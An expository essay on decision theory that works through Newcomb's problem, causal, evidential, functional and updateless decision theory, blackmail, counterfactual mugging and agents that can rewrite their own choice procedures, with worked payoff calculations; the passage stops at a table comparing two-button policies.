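# Decision theory when the environment responds to an agent's policy and the agent can change itself

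## Policies, predictors and the main decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The agent can be a person, a company or a computer program, as long as it has options, preferences over outcomes, and beliefs of varying strength. Most of the theory developed around choices in which nothing outside the agent depends on how the agent tends to choose. For example, a farmer deciding whether to harvest today has to consider whether it will rain, but how she tends to make such decisions doesn't affect the rain.

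In many choices, the agent's disposition to choose has effects of its own before the agent has chosen anything. For example, a lender offers money only to someone he judges likely to repay, and a trader who has obtained a rival's trading program can run it overnight to learn what it will do in the morning. How should an agent choose when the world can react to its dispositions? And if it could alter those dispositions, would it want to become a different kind of chooser, perhaps one that thinks longer before acting?

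The usual models leave little room for either question because, as the survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, they place the agent outside its environment. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. That world may contain copies of the agent or reliable predictions of it, and the agent can change its own workings. Much of the recent work comes from research on artificial intelligence, where this description applies almost literally because people can copy, read and rewrite a program. For instance, Soares and Fallenstein took up the subject in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) to define exactly what a good decision by a highly capable AI system would be. The central puzzle is older than that work and can arise even if the agent is not a machine.

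### Acts, priors and policies

An act is something the agent can do in its situation. To compare acts, decision theorists assign each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act.

Take a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has these utilities for her, where studying costs her some fun:

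| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | 1 | −8 |
| She does not study | 5 | −2 |

She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

An act *dominates* its rival if it does better in every possible state of the world, but dominance is a good reason to choose an act only if the states are independent of the act. Not studying dominates studying here, because the student is better off not having studied whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). She still has reason to study, because studying makes passing more likely. Weirich (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, uses a similar example to make this point. The main dispute in the theory is over what "independent"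 means here.

Suppose now that the exam is either easy or hard, with equal probability, and that a teacher will tell the student which it is before she chooses. If she studies, her chance of passing is 90% in both cases. If she does not, it is 40% on an easy exam and 0% on a hard one, which averages to the 20% above. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before hearing the news, here one half for each exam. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she has observed, where the probability of *S* conditional on *A* is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *A*. She rules out the possible worlds that conflict with what she heard and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. If she hears that the exam is easy, she values not studying at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8. If she hears that it is hard, she values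 not studying at −2. She values studying at 0.1 in both cases, as before.

Instead of waiting for the news, she could settle beforehand what to do in each case. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. A single entry in that rule, one observation with its action, is a policy-point. The student has four policies, and she can value each of them with her prior:

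| Policy | If told "easy" | If told "hard" | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always study | Study | Study | 0.1 |
| Study only for a hard exam | Do not study | Study | 0.45 |
| Study only for an easy exam | Study | Do not study | −0.95 |
| Never study | Do not study | Do not study | −0.6 |

Under the best policy, she does exactly what she would have done by waiting, updating and picking the best act. So in ordinary problems it hardly matters whether the theory is stated in terms of acts or policies. But this agreement assumes that what she would do on hearing "easy" doesn't affect what happens when she hears "hard". Suppose a teacher who knows her well sets a hard exam because she would slack off before an easy one. Her plan for the easy exam then affects how often she faces the hard one, even on days when no easy exam is set. Her environment is now *policy-dependent*,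 meaning that how it behaves depends on what she would do in other situations as well as on what she does.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, state it as follows. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and the contents can no longer change.

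| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to value the options is to ask how much money the agent should expect on learning that it had chosen each of them. Assume that utility is proportional to money and that the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent. If the agent takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99:

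0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

If it takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The same calculation appears in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and it favours one-boxing by $979,000. With these prizes, it favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, so doubting that near-perfect prediction is possible is not enough to dismiss the puzzle.

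The argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing. If box B is full, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Let *p* be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. The student's version of this argument failed because studying affects whether she passes, but the agent's choice has no effect on whether someone filled box B yesterday.

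According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, whether two-boxers repeat the student's mistake depends on the kind of independence a dominance argument requires. The contents of box B are *causally* independent of the choice but not *probabilistically* independent of it, since learning the choice would change anyone's estimate of what is inside.

### The evidential and causal formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes by probabilistic dependence: choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Write *a* for an act, *x* for what the agent has observed, *o* for a possible outcome and *U* for utility. The two quantities to maximise are then

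$$
\text{EDT:}\;\; \sum_{o} P(o \mid x,\, a)\,U(o)
\qquad\qquad
\text{CDT:}\;\; \sum_{o} P(o \mid x,\, \mathrm{do}(a))\,U(o)
$$

The only difference is the "do", which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To compute with do(*a*), one sets the act to *a*, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition causes both the act and the prediction, but the prediction is not downstream of the act, so the probability of a full box stays at *p* whichever act one sets. Ordinary conditioning treats the act as evidence, which can change the probabilities of past events as well as future ones, so the probability of a full box is 0.99 under one act and 0.01 under the other.

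There are several ways to write down a causal theory. In David Lewis's version of 1981, the agent divides its probability among "dependency hypotheses", each a complete account of how the things it cares about depend causally on what it does now. It then values an act *a* by

$$
\sum_{K} P(K)\,U(K \,\&\, a).
$$

Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. One is that box B holds $1 million whatever the agent does, and the other is that it holds nothing whatever the agent does. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more under both, so the recommendation is the same as with Pearl's graphs.

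The value CDT assigns to an act can differ from what an agent who performs that act should expect to receive. Suppose a causal agent knows that it will two-box, and therefore sets *p*, its probability that the opaque box is full, at 0.01. It values two-boxing at $11,000, which is what it should expect to collect. It values one-boxing at $10,000, although agents who one-box collect $990,000 on average. Evidential theorists find it hard to see why anyone would base a decision on the $10,000 figure. Causal theorists reply that the $990,000 is an average over agents who mostly found a full box, and that this agent's choice cannot affect whether its own box is full.

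In both theories, as written here, the agent updates on its observation *x* before it compares acts. In updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent instead chooses the response to *x* that is best according to its prior, without first updating on *x*.

### Why the disagreement has lasted

One-boxers ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who made the distinction between causal and evidential decision theory explicit in 1978, raised this objection to their own causal view. They replied that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays well for irrationality, irrational people will do well. The textbook compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer on average than those in economy, though buying the more expensive ticket did not make them richer. On this view, one-boxers had better options than two-boxers, a choice between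 $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum.

Two-boxers also have an argument that doesn't rely on a decision theory. A friend who could see into box B and wanted the agent to get as much money as possible would recommend taking both boxes, whether B was full or empty. The agent knows this without hearing from her, so two-boxers conclude that it should take both.

This is a strong argument about the moment of choice, but it doesn't address the day before. Nozick favored taking both boxes, though he suspected that an adequate solution would have to go much deeper than he had gone. More than fifty years later philosophers still disagree, and part of the reason may be that the two camps are evaluating different things. Two-boxers, like the friend, compare two acts with the contents of the box held fixed, while one-boxers, who point to the money, compare two kinds of agent, including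 the effect each kind has on the predictor.

### Changing the chooser

The difference matters in practice once the agent can act before the prediction is made. Here, *self-modification* means any action that changes how the agent will choose in some other situation. Examples include a program rewriting its own code and a person forming a habit or making a resolution she cannot later break.

Suppose that a causal agent learns today that the predictor will study it tomorrow and offer the boxes the day after. It can leave itself as it is or turn itself into an agent that takes only box B. Changing itself now can causally affect the prediction. Under CDT's formula, becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000, so the agent should change. Under the same formula, it should have taken both boxes if it had learned of the predictor only once the boxes were on the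 table.

The causal agent prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 on both days, as Yudkowsky (2010) observes in *Timeless Decision Theory*, so this is not a case of weak will. Ulysses, by contrast, had himself tied to the mast because he expected his preferences to change when he heard the Sirens. For the causal agent, only the effect of settling on one box changes, since doing so today can bring about a full box and doing so later cannot. Yudkowsky calls a decision procedure *reflectively inconsistent* if an agent using it wishes it had a different one. He argues that CDT is, as a matter of fact, reflectively inconsistent in Newcomb's problem, whatever one concludes about rationality.

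One reason to count this as a defect is that the verdict against CDT follows from CDT itself, so a causal theorist cannot dismiss it as the prejudice of a rival school. Another is that binding oneself in advance takes foresight and perhaps money, and an agent that meets the predictor without warning cannot do this. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, and that a theory that recommends abandoning it as soon as possible is a poor candidate.

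Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as causal theorists who hold that this kind of inconsistency over time is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a possible reason for this view. It can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box and still irrational to one-box, because CDT evaluates an act in the agent's actual circumstances, including any that result from poor preparation. The position is coherent, but it implies that an agent who prepares perfectly by CDT's standards will later perform an act that is irrational according to CDT.

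The argument from self-replacement needs a limit. If a powerful being pays people to reason badly, any sensible agent might take the payment, but this wouldn't show that its old way of reasoning was flawed. Yudkowsky therefore applies the test only to fair problems, in which the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on how it decides.

In the more recent literature, a property of an agent *tiles* if agents that have it see no gain in removing it from their later selves. CDT does not tile in Newcomb's problem. The term refers to the repeating pattern of a tiled floor: an agent makes a successor like itself, which makes another like itself, and so on, as in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. The successor may be a separate program or the same agent tomorrow. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties,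 with several versions of UDT as its main cases.

Tiling does not make an agent right, since an agent can be stable for a bad reason. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent so proud of its way of reasoning that no amount of money would persuade it to change. It turns down the chance to become a one-boxer and feels no regret, so it is reflectively consistent, but only because it values its way of reasoning more than anything that reasoning could get it.

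## What an environment can respond to: an act, a policy or a way of thinking

An agent may do badly because it chooses badly or because its environment penalises agents of its kind. To tell which, we need to know what its payoffs depend on. They may depend only on its acts, or also on what it would do in other situations or on the reasoning behind its behaviour.

### Three kinds of dependence

When a chess program plays a stranger, its payoffs depend only on its acts, because the opponent sees its moves and knows nothing else about it. Two programs that make the same moves against the same replies get the same result, even if they would have played differently in positions that never came up. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a model *dualistic* if the agent influences its environment only through its actions and the environment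 has no other information about it.

Blackmail is a case where payoffs depend on a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a blackmailer with information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that sends the agent a letter when it starts, then publishes the information unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay. If her predictions are perfect, an agent that would pay gets the letter and loses $1,000, while one that would refuse loses nothing, because its policy of refusing keeps her from starting the program.

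Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly. If she mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, a refuser loses $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 a payer loses. Paying becomes cheaper only when her error rate exceeds 0.1%.

Payoffs can depend on how an agent reasons. For example, an agent might always pick the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. This rule does badly in most problems, but it does very well if a mind reader rewards everyone who follows it and punishes everyone else. The mind reader would punish even an agent that chose the same acts in every situation, if it chose them by weighing their consequences.

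Newcomb's problem is harder to classify. The agent responds to only one observation, the two boxes in front of it, so its policy consists of a single policy-point and hardly differs from its act. If the predictor never errs, the act also fixes the payoff: one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,000. But the act doesn't cause the opaque box to be full or empty, so knowing that the payoff depends on the act isn't enough to classify the problem.

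### Correlation without causation

According to Everitt and colleagues, a problem resembles Newcomb's when an act changes the probability of some fact that it does not cause. An employer's guess about whether an employee is trustworthy can link an act to a fact in this way, and so can a parent's guess about what a child intends.

Such a link can also exist without a predictor. Suppose that half the population carries a parasite that makes people ill and also makes them fond of cats. If someone hands them a kitten, 80% of carriers will pet it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Petting the kitten is worth 1 unit of utility and the illness costs 10. An evidential agent takes petting as a sign of infection, so it values its options as follows:

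- Pet the kitten: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7
- Leave it alone: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

It leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent pets the kitten because it assigns a probability of 0.5 to infection either way, and so values petting at −4 and not petting at −5.

The causal answer looks right here, since leaving the kitten alone cures nobody. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices its own fondness for cats already has the evidence, so petting the kitten adds none. This reply is known as the tickle defence. Its drawback, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, is that agents following the versions of EDT that rely on it also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

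Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that recommends taking one box and petting the kitten. They use an older form of the kitten example, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and ask which promises a causal agent would want to make in advance. It would want to commit to one-boxing before the prediction, but it would see no point in committing not to smoke, because that would not affect the lesion. So a causal theorist can also recognise a difference between the two correlations.

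Yudkowsky and Soares say the difference is that the predictor reasons about an accurate model of the agent, whereas the lesion does not. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both display 7336 as the sum of 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. In their theory, functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results, taking into account that an accurate predictor would have reached the same output.

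This dependence is strongest when the agent faces a copy of itself. Suppose two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both get $1,000. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of the box.

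Some people who favour cooperating say the agent controls what her twin does. If the two are perfect copies with identical inputs, she can get her twin to cooperate by cooperating herself. She cannot change the twin's act from one thing to another, but in a deterministic world she cannot change the future in that sense either, since the past already fixes it. If people can nevertheless choose their future, it is hard to see why an agent couldn't choose what her twin does, or what a predictor foresaw yesterday.

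Others who would also cooperate think it is misleading to say that the agent controls the twin, since the twin could equally be said to control the agent. They prefer to say that one piece of reasoning runs in both and determines both acts. That reasoning may be only a small part of a person's thinking. A predictor can know that someone will take one box without knowing what he would draw on a blank sheet of paper. In that case, only his reasoning about the boxes has a counterpart in her model.

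The disagreement is partly verbal, since both sides recommend the same acts. But the second description makes it easier to see that a theory of this kind has to explain how similar two processes must be before an agent should treat their outputs as one choice. The calculators are an easy case because everyone agrees on what addition is. But a predictor who works from rough notes on someone's character is not literally running that person's reasoning. Causal graphs don't help here. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a logical connection between two programs is not a causal one and that their graphs leave it out. A causal theorist can accept everything about the calculators and still deny that an agent should choose an act for the sake of something the act does not cause.

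### How a utility function builds in a decision theory

It is difficult to describe a decision problem in a way that is neutral between decision theories. In Leonard Savage's classical theory, for example, the description includes the probability of each outcome under each act. Maximising expected utility gives EDT if these probabilities are conditional on the act, and CDT if they are probabilities under do(*a*). As Everitt and colleagues put it, Savage's theory therefore needs a description that already specifies whether the agent should act evidentially or causally.

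The same thing happens with the utility function. One way to write it is as a function from the agent's acts to a number. The agent computes the number for each act it might perform and picks the act with the highest. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction is then a fixed part of the function. Taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever the predictor expected, so the agent takes both, as a causal agent would. It can compute what any act would have earned, including acts it never performs, but considering a different act doesn't change the prediction.

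Utility can also be a single unknown number. The facts of the world, including what the agent is going to do, already determine how much the agent will receive, but it cannot calculate the amount before choosing. A single number has no input to vary, so the agent estimates it conditional on performing each act. This gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the agent behaves like an evidential agent.

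These estimates become unreliable for acts the agent is unlikely to perform, because conditioning on an act means dividing by its probability. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives an act a probability of 0.001, an error of 0.0001 in the numerator shifts the act's estimated value by 0.1. The problem gets worse for long sequences of acts, since any particular sequence is very improbable.

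Finally, utility can be a function of the agent's policy. The agent inserts a whole policy, which then applies wherever the environment consults its dispositions, including inside a prediction. Choosing the policy with the highest value is called policy selection. The blackmail letter separates it from the other two approaches:

| Form of the utility function | How the agent compares options | Newcomb's problem | Blackmail letter in hand |
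|---|---|---|---|
| Function of acts | Inserts each act and keeps the prediction fixed | Two boxes | Pays |
| Unknown number | Conditions on each act | One box | Pays |
| Function of the policy | Inserts each policy, which also changes the prediction | One box | Refuses |

Once the agent has the letter, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, whether the agent evaluates the act by intervening on it or by conditioning on it. If the agent evaluates policies instead, a policy of paying loses $1,000 and a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the sender doesn't send the letter to an agent who would refuse.

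The agent's choice depends on the type of function and also on which parts of the world change when the agent inserts a different option. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about which parts those are. For example, someone could write a function of acts for Newcomb's problem in which the prediction changes to match the act the agent inserts. The function would return $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so an agent that maximised it would take one box.

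Everitt and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in probability models. Their models contain a *hidden state*, meaning facts the agent cannot see that may influence both its acts and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether box B is full. A modeller can remove this state and make the probability that the box is full depend on the act, without changing the probability of anything the agent does or sees. Evidential agents choose as before, but a causal agent now makes the same choice as an evidential agent that conditions on its next act. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

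### Choices made in sequence

Many agents act, observe something, and then act again. Everitt and colleagues extend CDT and EDT to an agent that does this over a fixed lifetime. Its policy *π* assigns an act to every history *h* it might reach. The value of performing act *a* after history *h*, and following *π* from then on, is

$$
V_\pi(h,a)=\sum_{e} q(e)\,\bigl[u(e)+V_\pi(h,a,e)\bigr],
$$

where *e* is the next observation, *u*(*e*) is the utility that comes with it, and the last term is the value of continuing with *π* after seeing *e*. The theories differ in the probability *q*(*e*) that they give to the next observation:

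$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{action-evidential:}\quad & \mu(e \mid h,\,a)\\
\text{policy-evidential:}\quad & \mu(e \mid h,\,a,\,\pi \text{ from then on})\\
\text{causal:}\quad & \mu(e \mid h,\,\mathrm{do}(a))
\end{aligned}
$$

Here *μ* is the agent's model of the world, including its beliefs about its own future acts, so EDT has two versions. An action-evidential agent counts only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, while a policy-evidential agent also counts its planned later acts as evidence.

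Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT, by contrast, gives the same result whether the agent intervenes on its next act or on its whole policy. An intervention cuts the link from the hidden state to the act, so an act set this way is no evidence about the hidden state. Later acts also can't cause earlier observations. Intervening on them as well therefore doesn't change the probability of the next observation.

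All three theories require the policy to be *time consistent*, meaning that after every history it must recommend the act with the highest value at that point. This excludes plans that the agent would abandon when the time came. For example, a policy-evidential agent can't make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains, because once it was raining, that act would usually not be the best one available.

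To see the two evidential versions come apart, suppose that the agent may look inside box B before choosing. Its model makes a full box and an empty one equally likely at the start, and it makes the predictor right 99% of the time whether or not the agent looks. Everitt and colleagues calculate these values:

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
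| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Do not look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Do not look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Take the policy of looking and then taking one box whatever is inside. For the action-evidential agent, the act of looking is no evidence about the contents, so it expects to see a full box with probability 0.5. Once it has seen the contents, taking one box tells it nothing new. The policy is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. The policy-evidential agent counts its plan to take one box as evidence from the start, so its probability of seeing a full box is

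$$
\frac{0.5 \times 0.99}{0.5 \times 0.99 + 0.5 \times 0.01}=0.99,
$$

and the policy is worth $990,000.

However, neither agent can carry out this plan, because an evidential agent that has seen the contents will take both boxes to gain an extra $1,000. So although the agents disagree about the value of looking, both choose to take one box without looking.

A fee for not looking can make the two agents choose differently from each other. Suppose the fee is $600,000, so that staying ignorant and taking one box is now worth $390,000 to both. The action-evidential agent values looking and taking both boxes at $501,000, so it looks. The policy-evidential agent values the same plan at only $11,000, so it pays the fee.

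The policy-evidential agent has the better forecast here. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that looks and then takes both boxes will nearly always find box B empty. The action-evidential agent could predict this, because it can work out that it will take both, but its probability of 0.5 doesn't reflect this. The gap arises because the agent couldn't condition on an act of probability zero, so the model must keep some uncertainty about the agent's acts. If the action-evidential agent were practically certain that it would take both boxes after looking, it would already give a full box a probability of about 0.01, and the two calculations would nearly agree.

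Everitt and colleagues give their own example in which the choices differ, a version of the kitten problem where the agent can first pay a doctor to remove the parasite. They calculate that the action-evidential agent sees the doctor and the policy-evidential agent does not. But this result depends on how they model agents who have already fallen ill. These agents have no kitten in front of them but still perform an idle second act, and the calculation treats that act as evidence too. If the calculation left it out, the policy-evidential agent would value skipping the doctor at about −5.1 and seeing the doctor at −4, so it would also see the doctor.

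Conditioning on a policy also differs from policy selection. The policy-evidential agent updates on what it has seen, so it takes both boxes once it has looked, even though it estimated beforehand that it would do better if it could stick to taking one.

### Fair problems

Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by whether they win, meaning get the most utility. By this standard, CDT fails in Newcomb's problem and EDT fails in the kitten problem, so neither can be the final answer. But winning is a reasonable test only in problems that are fair in Yudkowsky's sense, where the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do.

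Under this definition, swapping the agent in a fair problem for another that would behave identically in every situation leaves the payoffs unchanged. Suppose a predictor scans an agent's brain and leaves box B empty solely because the agent follows CDT. This problem is unfair, because she would have filled the box for an agent that behaved identically but followed a different theory. Newcomb's problem passes this test, because its predictor fills box B for anyone she expects to take only that box, whether that person follows EDT, is superstitious or has promised a friend to do so.

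Two-boxers have long complained that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the complaint anyone would make about a mind reader who pays people for choosing by the alphabet. Her payments don't show that choosing by the alphabet is rational, and by the same reasoning the predictor's payments wouldn't count in favour of one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares give two answers. First, the mind reader pays for a procedure, while the predictor pays for an act that she foresees. Perhaps agents have no say in which procedure they run, but it would be much stranger to claim that they have no say in what they do. Second, choosing by the alphabet gives bad results in most other problems, so there is independent reason to think it irrational. Explaining the success of one-boxing in the same way assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the question under dispute.

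I find no easy way for the two-boxer around the second answer, but the first is less secure.

A deterministic agent's decision procedure and beliefs together determine its act. An agent cannot take only one box in Newcomb's problem while following causal decision theory (CDT), so to a CDT agent, a payment for one-boxing looks much like a payment for not following CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case of this kind. Someone keeps a copy of a functional decision theory agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The payoffs depend only on behaviour, so the problem passes the swap test, yet the original agent always loses and agents with other theories may win. A fairer comparison would have a causal agent play against a copy of a causal agent, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to translate a problem aimed at one theory into an equivalent problem aimed at another.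 They therefore call their notion of fairness informal, and a theorem that relies on fairness must state exactly what it assumes.

It is also unclear how much of an agent's behaviour should count. Yudkowsky and Soares count only what it does "in the dilemma at hand", while a broader definition would count what it does or would do anywhere. Imagine a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is unfair on the narrow definition, because she pays for behaviour in a different problem, but it is fair on the broad one, and an agent that chooses whole policies can respond to it. If the agent expects to meet both the mind reader and Newcomb's predictor, a policy of taking both boxes earns it $1,000,000 + $11,000 = $1,011,000 on average, and a policy of taking one earns $990,000. It should therefore plan to take both, which an agent that considers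 Newcomb's problem in isolation would miss.

A two-boxer can grant that Newcomb's problem is fair and still take both boxes. Fairness rules out payoffs that single out a way of reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should hold the prediction fixed when it compares acts. The two-boxer can still reply that one-boxers had better options.

This defence is not available in a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from Gibbard and Harper. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow, and he has perfectly predicted where she will be. She can stay, or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to be in, the other looks safer. If she settles on either city, she acts as though she had at least an even chance of surviving, although she knows that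 Death will find her.

Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. Letting it decide where she goes would give her an even chance of escaping. She turns it down because she calculates that it would not improve her chances. Death pursues every agent in the same way and the coin costs everyone the same, so she cannot blame her loss on having worse options than others.

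## Updateless choice and the information each policy may use

A perfect predictor never sends a blackmail letter to an agent that would refuse its demand, so the agent loses nothing by having that policy. Other good policies leave the agent worse off in some situations, and it may find itself in one of them.

### Counterfactual mugging

The best-known case comes from Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she predicts whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so and nothing otherwise. The agent knows these rules.

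Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is worth −$10 and refusing is worth $0.

Causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point. In Newcomb's problem, the evidential agent did well because its choice was evidence about a box it couldn't see into. Here it already knows how the coin landed, so its choice can't be evidence that it will receive the $100.

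An agent that heard about the game in advance could bind itself to pay. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits a larger sum if it refuses. But in his problem the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, too late to make such a contract. He also stipulates that the agent will never meet the predictor again and that the coin is deterministic. The agent therefore can't justify paying by expecting to profit next time, or by supposing that another version of it collects the money in a parallel world.

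One reader of Nesov's post proposed a more ordinary case. Two tickets remain in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and one of them must win. You are away, so a neighbour buys one for you for $100. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Some readers said they would repay him, since the ticket was worth an expected $5,000 when he bought it. Others answered that you will deal with your neighbour again, which is a reason to pay that the original problem leaves out.

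A symmetric version of the mugging removes luck. Whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for $10, and she gives the agent $100 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that would pay in both cases is certain to gain $90. A causal agent refuses in both cases because paying now has no effect on whether it gets the $100. It therefore ends up with nothing. So the argument for paying doesn't rest only on averaging over a toss that the agent knows it has lost.

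### Choosing one response or a whole policy

Updateless decision theory began with Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009). In the post, the agent is a program whose input is everything it remembers and perceives, and the world is a larger program that runs the agent at certain points. To choose an output, the agent works out what would happen throughout the larger program if it returned each possible output for its present input.

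In counterfactual mugging, the larger program runs the agent on the input "heads" if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, it runs the predictor's calculation of what the agent would do on the same input. The agent's answer to "heads" therefore affects what happens in both cases, so the agent averages over both and never sets the probability of tails to zero. Dai's agent may leave a possible world out of its calculation only if that world never runs the agent on its present input and doesn't depend on the agent's answer in any other way.

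Dai's first version is now called UDT 1.0. Write *p* for the prior, *u* for utility and *π*\* for the agent's own policy. After observing *o*, the agent chooses

$$
\pi^*(o)=\arg\max_{a}\;E_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^*(o)=a\bigr),
$$

which means the act *a* with the highest expected utility, by the prior, given that the agent's policy responds to *o* with *a*. An evidential agent would condition on two facts, that it has observed *o* and that it does *a*. A UDT 1.0 agent conditions only on the policy-point, "if I observe *o*, I do *a*", which can be true even if *o* never happens. For paying on heads, this expectation is $45, so the agent pays.

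The policy *π*\* appears on both sides of the formula because the agent is reasoning about a policy that its own calculation will determine. Demski and colleagues note that a program can avoid this apparent circularity with a quine, a technique that gives the program access to its own source code.

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time. Dai assumed that these responses would together form the best policy, since each instance of the agent accounts for how its choice correlates with those of other instances. In 2010 he reported an apparent counterexample, and a reader quotes his report in a comment on the post *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*.

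Demski and colleagues use two buttons to illustrate the difficulty. An experimenter asks the agent to press a red or a green button. She then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is its second turn, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. It knows these payoffs on both turns.

Suppose that the agent gives its other choice a probability *q* of being red, and that pressing one button rather than the other wouldn't change this estimate. Then the two buttons are worth

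- Green: (1 − *q*) × $10
- Red: *q* × $5

Red is worth more when 5*q* > 10 − 10*q*, or *q* > 2/3. If *q* is 0.8, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4. An agent with this belief on both turns presses red twice and gets $5, although it could have had $10. The other choice was red, as it expected, so experience gives it no reason to change its mind.

The mistake depends on the agent's prior. If the agent were sure that its two choices would match, green would be worth $10 and red $5, and it would press green. A defender of UDT 1.0 can therefore blame the agent's beliefs about itself rather than its decision rule. But the rule doesn't supply better beliefs, and an agent that expects to press red will press red, which makes its expectation correct.

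The problem also depends on the agent knowing which turn it is on. This gives it two policy-points to set, and selecting red at either one is a best response to selecting red at the other. If both turns looked the same, a single policy-point would cover them and UDT 1.0 would select green.

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$
\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_p\bigl(u \mid \pi^*=\pi\bigr).
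$$

For the buttons, this means comparing four policies:

| First turn | Second turn | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Green | $10 |
| Green | Red | $0 |
| Red | Green | $0 |
| Red | Red | $5 |

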